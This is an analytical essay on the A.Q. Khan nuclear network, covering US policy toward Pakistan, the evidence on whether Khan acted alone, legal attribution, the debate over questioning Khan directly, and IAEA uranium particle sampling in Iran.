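The administration's supporters mostly acknowledged the unequal treatment and defended it. Mike Pence, then a Republican congressman from Indiana, told the 2007 hearing that possessing nuclear technology was not in itself a cause for alarm. He said that British nuclear weapons posed no threat to the United States and that the aim was to keep the worst weapons from the worst leaders. Supporters could also point out that Pakistan, unlike Iran and Libya, was outside the NPT. American law did allow sanctions on such countries, but Bolton said the evidence was "not there to support" applying them to the Khan deals, according to Dawn's *No N-sanctions on Pakistan* (2004).

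Pence's reply is a good answer to a complaint about who has nuclear weapons, but a poor one to a complaint about who sells the means to make them. Britain had not sold centrifuges to Iran, while some of the leaders Pence had in mind had got their centrifuges from a partner of the United States.

Libya is a more awkward comparison for the administration than Iraq. Washington had long treated Libya as an enemy, yet it improved relations once Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes and opened them to inspectors. A consistent rule could reward disclosure by friends and enemies alike, but Pakistan received its rewards while disclosing much less. In April 2006 Libya let Swiss prosecutors interview witnesses in Tripoli, while Pakistan was still keeping Khan away from all foreign investigators.

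### What the critics wanted instead

Some members of Congress wanted to punish the Pakistani state. Dawn's *US sanctions ruled out* (2004) reported that several demanded renewed sanctions at a hearing that summer, and that Christina Rocca, the assistant secretary of state for South Asia, replied that no new evidence warranted them. Most of the critics' proposals, however, were ways to get information while keeping the relationship. Weiss wrote that the United States should engage with proliferators and use that engagement to prevent, halt or at least cap the spread of weapons. He called for an independent interrogation of Khan and an IAEA investigation. Albright wanted the IAEA and affected governments to question Khan's associates as well as Khan. He estimated that the network had about 50 active members and doubted that anyone outside the intelligence agencies could name 20. He also wanted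 trials in Pakistan and American help for the Swiss.

Ackerman proposed stopping military sales and aid until the United States had a complete picture of the network, but his committee defeated the amendment in 2005. His condition was demanding because nobody could be sure when the picture was complete. Weiss did not know whether withholding military aid would make Pakistan produce Khan, but he thought it made little sense to supply the equipment while still asking for answers.

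Curtis opposed such conditions. She argued that they would weaken Musharraf's position with commanders who already doubted that America was reliable, and she preferred to direct aid at specific goals, such as security at Pakistan's nuclear facilities. Her plan might have made another leak less likely, but it offered no way to find out what Khan had already sold.

At the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing, Sherman said he doubted that an interview with Khan would produce much. He wanted Pakistan's orders, shipping documents and payment records, which would identify suppliers in Europe, Dubai and the United States, and suggested that in return Washington might press Pakistan less about expanding its arsenal. He said nobody in Karachi would riot over the prosecution of a Danish company. Curtis agreed that handing over such information should not cause Musharraf trouble on the streets.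 Albright thought the idea could work, because the IAEA had already obtained centrifuge information from Pakistan without harming Musharraf.

This proposal dealt more directly than any other with the administration's fear for Musharraf, since it left Khan alone. It would have required the United States to tolerate more Pakistani bombs. Fitzpatrick also saw an obstacle unrelated to public opinion, because Pakistan still relied on those foreign suppliers for its own weapons programme. If he was right, handing over the files would have deprived Pakistan of parts it needed.

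## Pakistan's claim that Khan acted alone, and the evidence

In his memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006), later quoted in *Time*, Musharraf called the nuclear sales "a one-man act" in which neither the government nor the army took part. American officials took much the same view when they accepted the pardon, and the rest of their case depended on that view.

### Pakistan's defence

Musharraf said Khan acted out of greed. On the day he pardoned Khan, he said that investigators had questioned two former army chiefs, Mirza Aslam Beg and Jehangir Karamat, and found no evidence against them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistan and its proliferator*. In his memoir, Musharraf presented himself as the leader who caught Khan. He wrote that he put Khan under surveillance after hearing that North Korean nuclear experts were visiting KRL, and that Khan denied the visits. In 2000,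 intelligence officers searched a cargo plane bound for North Korea but found nothing.

Pakistan said Khan had been able to export centrifuges alone, without the state noticing, because it had built its bomb in secret and had trusted him to keep the work secret. When the government set up his organisation in 1976, it gave him a free hand to acquire what he needed "through any means". The phrase comes from Fox News' *The A.Q. Khan Report by Pakistan ISI*, the text of an undated report by Pakistan's military intelligence agency, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI). Khan's job included using cover companies and meeting suppliers in Dubai. KRL's security officers were there to keep foreign spies out, and they reported to Khan. Between 1988 and 1999 the president, the prime minister and the army chief shared power uneasily, so no single person had a full view of the laboratory. In February 2004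 a Pakistani official told reporters that a security lapse had allowed the transfers (RFE/RL, 2004).

Pakistan also complained of unfair treatment. European firms had sold to Khan for decades, and the ISI ended its report by blaming a "vast underground network of western suppliers". Perkovich (2006), reviewing a history of the network, highlighted its theme that proliferation can occur without breaking international criminal law. Pakistan could reasonably ask why it should hand over a national hero when other countries had barely punished his suppliers.

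In remarks published with Khan's apology, Musharraf ruled out an outside investigation, saying, "This is a sovereign country." His foreign minister, Khursheed Kasuri, said inspectors could not "peep into" Pakistan's programme but that Pakistan would help them investigate Iran's.

The complaint about the suppliers is fair, but it justifies punishing more people, not excusing Pakistan. Sovereignty determines which country could put Khan on trial, but not whether Pakistan owed other countries an account of what he had sold.

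### What international law required

Pakistan had a stronger case when it said that it had signed no treaty forbidding the exports. The NPT bars its five recognised nuclear powers from helping other states make nuclear weapons, but Pakistan could not have joined as one of them because the treaty reserves that status for states that tested a weapon before 1967. As an ordinary member, it would have had to ensure that IAEA safeguards covered any enrichment equipment it exported to a country without nuclear weapons. Khan's secret deliveries to Iran and Libya would have broken that rule. It is less clear whether his drawings would have, because the rule covers equipment and material but does not mention designs.

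Under general international law, a state is responsible for a wrong only if the conduct counts as its own, which lawyers call attribution, and breaches an obligation that the state has accepted or that binds every state. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on attribution in 2001. Under Article 7, as quoted in the ICRC's *International Law Commission Report*, a state is responsible for the conduct of an official body or a person with governmental authority who "acts in that capacity", even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. According to the commission's commentary, reproduced by the African human rights institute IHRDA, improper motives make no difference when someone acts "under colour of authority". A state can also be responsible for the conduct of a public institution that its own law treats as independent.

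These rules weaken the claim that Khan acted alone. KRL was a state laboratory, and Khan headed it until 2001. When he used its staff to send machines from its stock abroad, he was probably acting in an official capacity, whether or not he was also enriching himself. His middlemen's orders for parts from European and Malaysian factories look more like private business, especially after he left KRL.

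A state is not legally responsible for purely private conduct, but it can be responsible for failing to prevent it. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Lawyers call the broader duty to take reasonable preventive steps "due diligence". Responsibility under this duty depends heavily on what the government knew or should have known.

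But under either attribution or due diligence, Pakistan would be responsible only if it had breached an international obligation, and it is hard to find one that bound it at the time. The Security Council did not require all states to control private proliferators until April 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540. Pakistan's best legal defence was therefore that no clear rule forbade the sales. The claim that Khan acted alone would have helped it much less. That claim mattered more in Washington, partly because American sanctions law could penalise a government that had taken part in the sales.

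### What Khan told his interrogators

The main public evidence that Khan acted alone was his confession, but by several accounts he told his interrogators that others were involved. Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the military body in charge of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, briefed 20 Pakistani journalists on the written confession on 1 February 2004. According to the Arms Control Association, three of them said Khan had defended himself by naming others. He claimed that two associates of former prime minister Benazir Bhutto, both now dead, had pressed him to sell, that Beg had approved the help to Iran, and that two former army chiefs had supported the deal with North Korea. Rediff reported that a senior Pakistani investigator told The Washington Post that Khan had also implicated Musharraf.

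Three days later, Khan cleared the government completely on television. Pakistan accepted his word on what he had sold but rejected his first account of who had approved it. Rejecting that account could be reasonable, because a suspect has a motive to spread the blame. But Khan also had a motive to clear his superiors, since he was in their custody and they were about to decide whether to pardon him.

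Officials at the briefing dated the sales from 1989 to 2000. Those dates suited Musharraf, who took power in October 1999, because they placed nearly all of the trade under his predecessors. But American officials told reporters that nuclear aid from Pakistan had reached North Korea in 2002 and Libya in autumn 2003 (Taipei Times, 2004). Bush came to doubt what the inquiry was producing. "Either he's getting nothing, or he's not being forthcoming," he said of Musharraf in a private conversation with Vladimir Putin, quoted by Firstpost. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, obtained transcripts of Bush's talks with Putin through a lawsuit.

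### The statement, the letter and the ISI report

In 2011 Fox News published three documents from Simon Henderson, a British journalist who had become an analyst at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy. The documents, which Khan had supplied to Henderson, were a thirteen-page statement written for Pakistani investigators, a letter to Khan's wife, and the ISI report.

On 10 December 2003, fearing arrest, Khan wrote to his wife (*A Letter Written by A.Q. Khan to His Wife*). He told her to contact Henderson if the government moved against him, and claimed that Karamat had taken $3 million from the North Koreans through him. The letter has some value as evidence because Khan wrote it before anyone had pardoned him, confined him or, in his view, broken promises to him. However, he meant it as insurance, and accusing powerful people would have served that purpose whether or not they were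 guilty.

The longer statement, *A.Q. Khan's Thirteen-Page Confession*, gives the same sum of money and names many more people, but it contains less first-hand evidence of approval than it seems to. Khan wrote that he helped Iran when General Imtiaz Ali, Bhutto's defence adviser, told him to, because he "knew he must have obtained clearance from the Prime Minister". For Libya, he relied on the word of Zafar Niazi, the Bhutto family's dentist and confidant. He described an army chief giving him permission directly only in the case of North Korea. He was also careless about dates, placing Iran's 1979 revolution in 1985.

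Khan wrote that North Korea had received 200 kilograms of plutonium from the Russians in the mid-1950s. In Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011), the nuclear analyst Jeffrey Lewis calculated that this would have been about two-thirds of the plutonium the Soviet Union separated from its 1955 production, and historians working in Soviet-era archives had found no hint of such a gift. Lewis concluded that Khan "would say just about anything to evade responsibility". That is a little harsh on this example, because Khan attributed the story to a North Korean official and may have believed it. But he did use it to argue that his own sales had done no harm.

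The ISI report is potentially more damaging to Pakistan because it shows a government agency contradicting the government. The ISI wrote that KRL gave Iran drawings and components on the "decision/approval/directive" of General Imtiaz, a prime minister's adviser, and blamed the "personal obligations of previous governments". According to Fox News' *New A.Q. Khan Documents Suggest Pakistan Spread Nuclear Weapon Technology*, the report went to Western intelligence agencies after Pakistan refused to let them question Khan. If so, Pakistan was telling foreign governments that Imtiaz had authorised the sales while telling its own public that nobody had.

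This admission calls for caution. Imtiaz had died in 2003, and Bhutto was one of Musharraf's main political rivals. The ISI's report leaves out North Korea, the case in which Khan accused army chiefs most directly. It also repeats Khan's excuses and some of his odd phrases, such as "not to talk of" for "let alone". The writer probably worked from Khan's statement, so the two documents should not count as independent evidence.

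Khan kept a diary for more than 40 years. Henderson read it and described it in *What AQ Khan's Diaries Tell About Pakistan's Drive for a Nuclear Bomb*, after Khan died in 2021. Entries from the 1980s and 1990s would be better evidence than a statement to interrogators, although they would still be Khan's version.

### House arrest and retraction

Pakistan kept Khan under house arrest for five years. In 2008 he began to take back his confession in interviews. According to C3S, an Indian research centre, he said that Musharraf had sent him to North Korea in 1999 to buy shoulder-fired missiles, and that a general had gone with him on a special plane. In February 2009 the Islamabad High Court declared him a free citizen, under terms agreed with the government that neither side published. Dawn's *Dr Khan clarifies remarks about Shujaat, S. M. Zafar* carries the transcript of a later television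 interview in which he said he had been promised, in return for confessing, that he would be "a totally free man" and have his reputation restored.

The government soon tried to silence Khan again. Arms Control Wonk (2010) noted that Prime Minister Yousuf Raza Gilani met military chiefs and legal advisers in January 2010 to discuss Khan's unrestricted contacts. Gulf News' *Khan affirms story on nuclear dealings* reported that prosecutors accused Khan of leaking national secrets and asked judges to stop him from making new statements to foreign journalists.

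By then Khan was bitter and wanted to restore his name, so the retraction adds little to his earlier accusations. The charge of leaking secrets might support them more, because a false story about the army would be libel, not a secret. But Khan had also talked about Pakistan's nuclear exchanges with China, and prosecutors could have wanted to protect those while regarding the rest of what he said as lies.

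### Official aircraft and the export advertisement

Some evidence does not depend on Khan's word. Official cargo planes sometimes carried the network's goods to middlemen abroad, according to the Arms Control Association's history. Khan could not have arranged these flights without help from other parts of the state. However, his laboratory, KRL, also sold conventional weapons abroad and imported missile parts, so officials had an innocent reason to approve a flight. The flights therefore show that Khan could use state resources. Showing that officials knew what he was doing would require evidence that someone outside his circle had inspected the cargo.

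Khan wrote that security staff always checked cargo entering and leaving KRL. The army's spokesman said in Dawn's *ISPR* (2004) that the army had questioned two brigadiers who had worked on KRL's security, and promised to investigate anyone else if evidence emerged against them. If the brigadiers took orders from Khan, they may have known about the exports without telling the army's leaders.

Pakistan's government published a notice on how to export nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges. Weiss dated it to 1999, while *AQ Khan's Deals for the Bomb*, an article in the student magazine Brown Political Review, gives 2000 and argues that the government must have been involved at some level. The notice is poor evidence that officials approved Khan's sales, because a government that wants to control exports also has to publish a list of goods and a licensing procedure, and Khan's sales went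 through no such procedure. But it does show that by then officials regarded centrifuges as something a Pakistani organisation might export, which makes it harder to believe that the possibility had never occurred to them.

### Iran, Libya and North Korea compared

An official with the power to stop a sale could have approved it, knowingly let it go ahead, or negligently failed to find out about it. The evidence differs by country.

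| Customer | Approval by a senior official | Knowledge among senior officials | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Probable for the early transfers, but by whom is unclear; doubtful for 1994–96 | Very likely, at least of the offers | Clear |
| Libya | Unlikely for the main deliveries | Possible, with little direct evidence | Clear, especially after 2000 |
| North Korea | Plausible, but mostly on Khan's word | Likely | Clear |

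Witnesses connect Beg with Iran more often than any other officer. He admitted that in 1991 he had proposed a military alliance with Iran and Afghanistan, but denied approving nuclear transfers. "I would not be stupid enough to do such a thing," he told a reporter in 2004, adding that KRL had not been under his command. Henry Rowen, a former Pentagon official, said that in January 1990 Beg threatened to share nuclear technology with Iran if Washington cut off arms sales. Former members of Nawaz Sharif's government said that in 1991 Beg urged Sharif, then prime minister, to sell the technology to Iran. If these accounts are right, Beg wanted a nuclear deal with Iran, but they do not prove that he ordered any of Khan's deliveries.

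Bhutto said in 2007 that her government had known nothing about transfers to Iran, according to NDTV. But she had also said that the Iranian leader Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani told her in 1989 that Pakistan's military had offered nuclear technology, and that she did not approve the offer. By her own account, she knew as prime minister that someone in the military was offering the technology.

Khan said he gave Iran parts of two old P-1 machines and two sets of drawings in about 1989, on Imtiaz's instructions. But Iran told the IAEA that it received a very similar delivery in 1987, before Bhutto took office and Imtiaz became her adviser. Khan may have moved the date to share the blame, or he may have been describing a second, similar package. If the 1987 date is right, any approval probably came from the government of General Zia ul-Haq, the military ruler who died in 1988. Weiss thought the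 sale probably followed a nuclear cooperation agreement that the two countries had made in 1986. Khan wrote that he allowed the larger deliveries of 1994–96 because officials had "earlier sanctioned" help for Iran, and he did not claim any new approval for them.

The claim that Khan acted alone is strongest for Libya. Khan's only claim of approval came second-hand from Niazi, and Bhutto left office for the last time in November 1996, before Libya received its first centrifuges. Many of the later parts came from factories abroad and never entered Pakistan, so officials there had less chance of noticing them. According to UPI's *Khan's Nuclear Network, A Criminal Gang* (2004), a 2004 study by the Institute for Science and International Security found that the Pakistani government did not direct the network but allowed it to function. That finding fits Libya better than it fits the other customers.

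Pakistan was severely negligent even if Khan acted alone. The ISI wrote that Khan kept drawings, including those of the nuclear device, in a rented flat in Dubai, and that his middlemen must have copied them for Libya. Musharraf, by his own account, already suspected Khan in 2000, but let him travel while Libya was receiving the weapon documents and its largest shipments. Farhatullah Babar, an opposition politician, asked what "the security people and intelligence agencies" had been doing if Khan had acted alone. The agencies may have been reluctant to disturb a network that Pakistan still needed. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Khan said in a 2009 television interview that he used the same suppliers for Iran and Libya as for Pakistan's own programme.

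Khan reportedly told ISI officers that he wanted to help other Muslim countries improve their security (Lin, *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*). North Korea is not a Muslim country, but it was selling missiles that Pakistan's army wanted. Khan wrote that he led a delegation there after the prime minister and the army chief approved the missile contract. North Korean engineers then stayed at KRL with official permission and worked in the shops where its staff assembled centrifuges.

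According to Khan, Karamat asked for money for secret army funds and received $500,000 from the North Koreans in 1996. Khan said they later offered another $2.5 million in exchange for enrichment technology, and Karamat, by then army chief, "agreed and gave me a go-ahead". Khan said he supplied 20 P-1 centrifuges and four P-2s. Karamat told Fox News the bribery allegation was "preposterous, false and a malicious fabrication". Pakistan had appointed him ambassador to Washington in 2004, the year it investigated Khan.

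Khan later released a letter from a North Korean official, written in English in 1998, to support his accusations. The Washington Post reported on it in July 2011, and Foreign Policy Blogs' *Did He or Didn't He?* (2011) summarised the claims. Arms Control Wonk (2011) questioned whether the letter was genuine, noting that it came from Khan and flattered him. If genuine, it would be the best evidence yet that a Pakistani army chief approved a sale, but it would not show whether the money reached Karamat, since it all passed through Khan.

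Musharraf wrote in his memoir that North Korea received "nearly two dozen" centrifuges, which is close to Khan's total of 24. He probably took the figure from Khan's confession, so he seems to have accepted Khan's account of the machines while rejecting what Khan said about the generals. Khan's story also supports Musharraf on another point, because if North Korea paid cash for the centrifuges, they were not simply a substitute for money that Pakistan owed for missiles.

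The evidence that Pakistan's government knew of the transfers is stronger than the evidence that it approved them. American officials reportedly asked Sharif in 1998 to end nuclear dealings with North Korea, and he promised only that Pakistan would not transfer nuclear weapons. After that, his government could hardly claim it had not been warned. The transfers that American officials dated to 2002 are also hard to blame on Khan alone, because he had left KRL the year before. Either he could still get equipment out of the laboratory, or someone else was sending it.

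## Whether Washington needed to question Khan directly

Khan was the obvious person to ask how centrifuge equipment could still have reached North Korea after he left KRL. No American investigator is publicly known to have asked him in person. Washington sent its questions through the Pakistani government, and the Bush administration at first said this was enough.

### How the questions reached Khan

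Gary Ackerman told Royce's subcommittee in May 2006 that the United States gave its questions to Pakistan's government, which was supposed to put them to Khan and pass back his answers. Ackerman said Washington could not be sure that the answers came from Khan. Brad Sherman added that foreign investigators had put only a few questions to Khan, and that he could reply at his leisure.

The pardon reinforced Pakistan's control over Khan's questioning. In testimony to the House International Relations Committee (2004), Bolton said Musharraf had made the pardon conditional on Khan stopping all proliferation and cooperating fully with Pakistan's own investigation. Bolton believed Khan was meeting both conditions. But only Pakistani investigators could judge whether he was cooperating fully, because nobody else had heard his answers.

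### Whether the United States asked for access

The American position changed without announcement. The Congressional Research Service, citing Bolton's testimony of March 2004, reported that officials claimed they had not asked for access to Khan and had not thought it necessary. By December, officials were indicating that American intelligence had been unable to get access. In January 2005 the Congressional Research Service (2005) cited press reports that Pakistan "has denied access to Khan", and in May it wrote that the administration had largely acquiesced in Pakistan's refusal.

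These statements do not have to conflict. On the day of the pardon, Musharraf had ruled out an outside investigation, so Pakistan had in effect refused before anyone asked. Officials could truthfully say they had made no request while knowing Pakistan would refuse one.

In February 2005, Senator Olympia Snowe asked Porter Goss, the director of the CIA, whether the administration had pressed Pakistan to let an American question Khan directly. Dawn's *US pressed Pakistan for access to Khan* reported that Goss confirmed that it had, but his quoted words are much vaguer. He said he wanted "to be very careful how I answer", spoke of "continuous attention to this matter", and offered to explain in private. He did say that Pakistan was sharing information.

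Royce made the plainest public statement that Washington had asked to question Khan, telling his subcommittee in 2006 that Khan remained off limits "despite requests by the IAEA, the U.S. and others to interview him". He did not say who had made the American request, or when. Leonard Weiss told the same hearing that Musharraf had refused to produce Khan and that Washington was not pressing Musharraf hard enough. Most likely, the administration did not ask in the first months, asked privately at some point in the next two years, and let the matter drop when Pakistan said no. No published document proves that it made a formal request.

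Pakistan wanted to end the discussion, and in early May 2006 its foreign ministry said that the investigation was closed and that Pakistan had shared its conclusions with the United States, the IAEA and other countries. But in 2007 the State Department's spokesman, Sean McCormack, said that Washington still did not know everything about the network's activities, Dawn reported. That July a senator asked Nicholas Burns, the under secretary of state for political affairs, about Pakistan's cooperation. Burns replied that the United States had not had "personal, consistent access" to Khan, according to *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, a report for Congress (Kerr and Nikitin 2011). He added that he did not have "all the details of everything we've done". His wording does not rule out occasional or secret contact, though nothing public suggests that any took place.

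In May 2008 Khan said on Pakistani television that he would not cooperate with American or IAEA investigators, so the end of his house arrest in February 2009 did not make him available to them. Pakistan's foreign ministry repeated that month that the case was closed. A few weeks earlier, the State Department had weakened its public case for demanding an interview by announcing that the network was "no longer operating". If Washington asked to question Khan between then and his death in October 2021, the request seems to have stayed private.

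### What written questions could achieve

The relay did produce useful information. In December 2004 a senior administration official said that Pakistan had supplied "a good volume of information". According to Dawn's *State Dept report criticizes Dr Khan* (2004), the official said this had exposed significant proliferation networks "that we would never have known about", though more work remained. The official was defending the policy, but David Albright, who was criticising it, also told Royce's subcommittee that Pakistan had given a lot of valuable information in writing.

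Written questions work best when the answer is short and someone can check it. If Khan named a supplier, investigators could compare the name with Libyan invoices or visit the firm. They work badly when the first answer is evasive, because each follow-up requires another request to a foreign government, and the suspect has time to consult the people he might implicate. The questions also reveal to that government how much Washington knows. An interviewer in the room can immediately ask a follow-up, produce a document that contradicts the answer, or return to the subject an hour later to see whether the story has changed. Seeing the suspect's face probably matters less than these advantages, because people are poor at spotting lies from someone's manner.

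Koch told the subcommittee that nobody knew for sure whether Khan had given Iran complete P-2 centrifuges. When Royce asked whether anyone had put the question to Pakistan, Albright said the reply was "just a denial". Someone interviewing Khan directly could have asked why his deputy thought otherwise, where the network kept its sample machines and what had happened to each one.

Pakistani officials could also remove whatever they did not want Washington to read. Khan had accused former army chiefs of approving sales, and his answers about them would have had to go through a government the army ran. According to the Congressional Research Service, The New York Times reported in December 2004 that the administration had learned little new from Pakistan about where Khan had obtained the weapon plans found in Libya. Pakistan had reason to withhold a full answer, which might have exposed China's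 suspected help and Pakistan's own early weapon design. That same month, the unnamed official praised the information Pakistan had provided on the network. Both accounts are plausible if Pakistan was more willing to identify foreign middlemen than to discuss its own weapons.

Albright said that Pakistan refused to tell investigators what it had bought from the network for its own programme. If investigators found that a workshop had made 5,000 rotors and that Libya had received 3,000, they would still need to know how many went to Pakistan to tell whether any had gone to an unknown customer.

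An interview would not have removed all these obstacles. Tom Tancredo, a Colorado Republican, asked the subcommittee what Americans could expect to learn by questioning Khan in surroundings they did not control. He thought the evidence plainly pointed to Pakistan's government and that Washington should focus on forcing that government to talk. Koch agreed that an interview under tight restrictions might yield little, and Albright accepted that Pakistan could simply tell its scientists to lie.

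Tancredo's argument is good against a single supervised meeting, which might have let Pakistan say it had cooperated, but it is less persuasive against repeated interviews with Khan and his associates. Koch pointed out that Mohammed Farooq, who had allegedly handled the network's foreign supplies, probably knew many of the details. Koch also noted that IAEA inspectors had learned a great deal in Iran, whose government did not want to cooperate, by painstakingly checking one account against another. Khan often changed his story, which would have made any one interview unreliable but would also have given a well-prepared interviewer contradictions to ask about.

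Weiss wanted to ask Khan for documents that might support his accusations against the generals. This was sensible, because Khan later gave Simon Henderson papers, some of which American investigators could have requested years earlier.

### Libya, Tahir and the Tinners

The administration's claim that it did not need Khan is more convincing if other people could supply the same information. Libya came closest to doing so. Albright told the subcommittee that it was the only one of the three known customers whose purchases investigators understood fairly completely. Libya's records also showed that some parts were missing, which Pakistan had not volunteered. Koch testified that Libya had paid for rotors, pumps and ring magnets that never arrived, and that investigators had since found only a few of them.

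B.S.A. Tahir, Khan's deputy, was in custody in Malaysia. Malaysian police questioned him and published a summary of his account in February 2004. He said he had arranged to ship two containers of used centrifuge equipment to Iran in the mid-1990s, and that an Iranian had paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. According to Koch, Tahir also told interrogators that Khan had probably supplied Iran with three sample P-2 machines, because Khan normally gave customers samples. The IAEA later found no credible evidence of such machines in Iran, so Tahir may have been guessing from what Khan had done for Libya.

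By the end of 2004, the Americans had reportedly not gained access to Tahir either, so they were relying on Malaysia to question him, as they relied on Pakistan to question Khan. But Malaysia had no nuclear weapons to protect, and Tahir's account of the Iranian sale was specific enough for inspectors to check against other evidence.

The most unusual source was the Tinner family in Switzerland. Urs Tinner had arranged manufacturing equipment for the Malaysian factory and given it centrifuge designs. In 2009 he said on Swiss television that he had worked for the CIA and had tipped it off about the cargo of the *BBC China*. If so, the United States had an informant who knew what the factory was making and where the parts were going. His role might also help explain why Washington had not answered Swiss prosecutors' requests for help.

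Even this source had gaps. Albright testified that the Tinners had allegedly got an unwitting Swiss company to make another centrifuge component. An associate in Turkey built it into motor assemblies, which also travelled on the *BBC China*. American intelligence did not know the assemblies were aboard, and they reached Libya after the ship's other centrifuge parts had been seized. Either the family had not told the CIA about them, or the CIA had failed to use the information.

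In June 2008 Albright published an essay on an advanced nuclear weapon design found on the Tinners' computers in Switzerland, which Arms Control Wonk covered under the heading *Pakistani Design In Switzerland*. A month earlier, the Swiss government had announced that it had destroyed weapon plans from the family's files to stop them from spreading. Two years earlier, Albright had told Congress that Iran's missile work raised the question of whether the network had supplied a better design than the one found in Libya. The Swiss discovery showed that the network had held such a design, but not that Iran had received it.

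These sources were good on the parts of the trade that middlemen had handled, such as factories, shipping and payments, but much weaker on North Korea. Koch said most investigators believed that Khan and a few senior lieutenants had dealt with that country directly. Tahir and the Tinners might therefore have known little about the sales, and North Korea, unlike Libya, was not going to open its records.

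### What Khan could have answered

The main gaps differed in how long they lasted and in how much Khan was likely to know.

| Question | How long it stayed open | Whether questioning Khan could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| How large was North Korea's enrichment programme? | Until at least 2010; still only partly answered | Partly: he knew what he had sold, but not what North Korea then built |
| Who had copies of the weapon designs? | Never settled | Partly: he knew whom he had given them to, but perhaps not who had copied them |
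| Was there a further customer? | Never settled | Probably, but he had a reason to hide one |
| Did Iran receive P-2 machines? | Until about 2007 | Yes, but inspectors made progress without him |
| Which senior Pakistanis knew or approved? | Never settled | Yes, especially if he produced documents |

F. Michael Maloof, a former Pentagon analyst, argued in The Washington Times that the United States needed to debrief Khan to assess the threat from Iran and North Korea. He was too pessimistic about Iran, where inspectors could visit sites and examine equipment. Albright made the more modest claim that better information could narrow the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a weapon, then reported as five to ten years.

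Maloof's argument fits North Korea better. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that the country was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by mid-decade. A North Korean vice minister told visiting Americans in January 2004 that no such programme existed. Outsiders did not see a plant until November 2010, when North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. Even in 2011, Kerr and Nikitin wrote only that North Korea "may also have a uranium-based nuclear weapons program".

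Khan could have described the machines and drawings he supplied to North Korea, the training he gave its engineers and the problems they brought to him. This would have helped analysts judge how soon the country could make its own centrifuges. But he could not have told them how many it went on to build, or where. Musharraf's figure of nearly two dozen supplied machines, made public in 2006, did little to settle the size of the programme. Details of what the engineers had learned would have been more useful than a better count of those machines.

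Khan could have said whether he gave weapon designs to Iran or North Korea. The IAEA had found a document in Iran on shaping uranium metal into hemispheres, a step in making a bomb. Iran said the document came from the network but denied receiving a complete weapon design. Khan's answer would have been useful, but by 2004 investigators probably could not have reliably counted the copies, because his middlemen had been able to copy both drawings and electronic files. Prompt questioning might still have helped investigators find some files before their owners moved them. Albright said that slow investigations had given members of the network time to cover their tracks.

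The missing Libyan parts were the main physical evidence for another customer. They might have gone to Iran, North Korea or an unknown buyer, but frightened suppliers could also have hidden or destroyed them. IAEA investigators expected to find some in a Dubai warehouse. Tahir and the other middlemen handled the goods, so they would probably have been better witnesses than Khan to where the parts went.

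Khan was the better witness on whom he had approached. Weiss said that he and his associates had visited Syria, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Algeria, Sudan, Chad, Mali and Niger, among other countries. The evidence that any of them bought centrifuges was thin:

- Ackerman said the CIA had revealed sales to Syria. Koch's version was that American intelligence had told Congress only of an offer, and several Israeli officials told him they were not overly concerned about it.
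- Saudi Arabia attracted suspicion because Khan went there often and Prince Sultan bin Abdul Aziz had visited KRL. Koch thought the country lacked the industry for a secret weapons programme and would be more likely to seek a Pakistani promise of nuclear protection.

On this subject, though, Khan had a strong reason to lie, because the foreign ministry's version of the pardon did not cover sales he had not confessed. Direct access would have worked better if Pakistan had first promised not to prosecute him for anything he disclosed. Such a promise would have been even more lenient than the pardon, but it would have produced information that the pardon did not.

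Direct questioning would have improved most on relayed questions in establishing whether senior officers had approved the sales. Foreign inspectors could examine centrifuges and bank transfers, but Khan was the main witness to his conversations with generals, and the Pakistani government, which relayed his answers, had an obvious interest in what he said. He might have lied to an American interviewer too, but the interviewer could have asked for dates, witnesses and papers before years of resentment further coloured his account.

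Khan's answers could also have caused difficulties for Washington. Bolton told the House International Relations Committee that if the United States had information about complicity at the top of Pakistan's government, "we would act on it". Credible evidence of this from Khan would have forced Washington to keep or break that promise within weeks of Pakistan's designation as a major non-NATO ally. No public evidence shows that officials avoided interviewing Khan for this reason.

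## What Pakistan gave the inspectors investigating Iran

Musharraf had refused to give the IAEA documents or let it investigate inside Pakistan, but his foreign minister, Khursheed Kasuri, promised to "fully cooperate" with the agency's inquiry into Iran, in remarks published with Khan's apology. Pakistan had no legal duty to cooperate, because it was outside the NPT and inspectors had no right to enter KRL. Kasuri's offer mattered most in a dispute over microscopic particles of uranium.

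### Why the particles mattered

Inspectors had found particles of highly enriched uranium at several places in Iran, some of it at about 70 per cent. Iran said it had never used centrifuges to enrich uranium beyond 1.2 per cent and that the particles had arrived on second-hand parts. If that was untrue, Iran might have a secret enrichment plant or an undeclared stock of imported uranium, and it could be much closer to a bomb than outsiders knew. In November 2004 the IAEA was still considering both possibilities, as well as contaminated equipment from a supplier it had not identified.

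To trace such particles, an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the uranium on it. The share of uranium-235 shows how enriched the material is. Uranium-236, which forms in reactors and is almost absent from nature, suggests that the enrichment plant used recycled reactor fuel. The laboratory can then compare the results with particles from a suspected source. A match is strong evidence but not proof, because two plants with similar feed and enrichment levels could leave similar traces.

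By November 2004 the agency had taken about 300 samples in Iran, and several results favoured Iran's account. Inspectors found particles of uranium enriched to about 54 per cent on imported parts and on rotors that Iran had assembled from them. They also found such particles in a pilot plant at Natanz, which had not yet begun operating and so could not have produced them. Samples from the imported parts and from the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran contained practically no depleted uranium, which an enrichment plant makes in larger quantities than enriched uranium.

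Other results did not fit well with Iran's claim that imported parts had contaminated the Iranian-made ones. In June 2004 the IAEA reported that the Iranian-made parts carried mostly low-enriched uranium, while the imported parts carried both low- and high-enriched particles. Contamination should have left similar traces on both. The agency later suggested that measuring equipment used on both sets of parts might have spread the particles.

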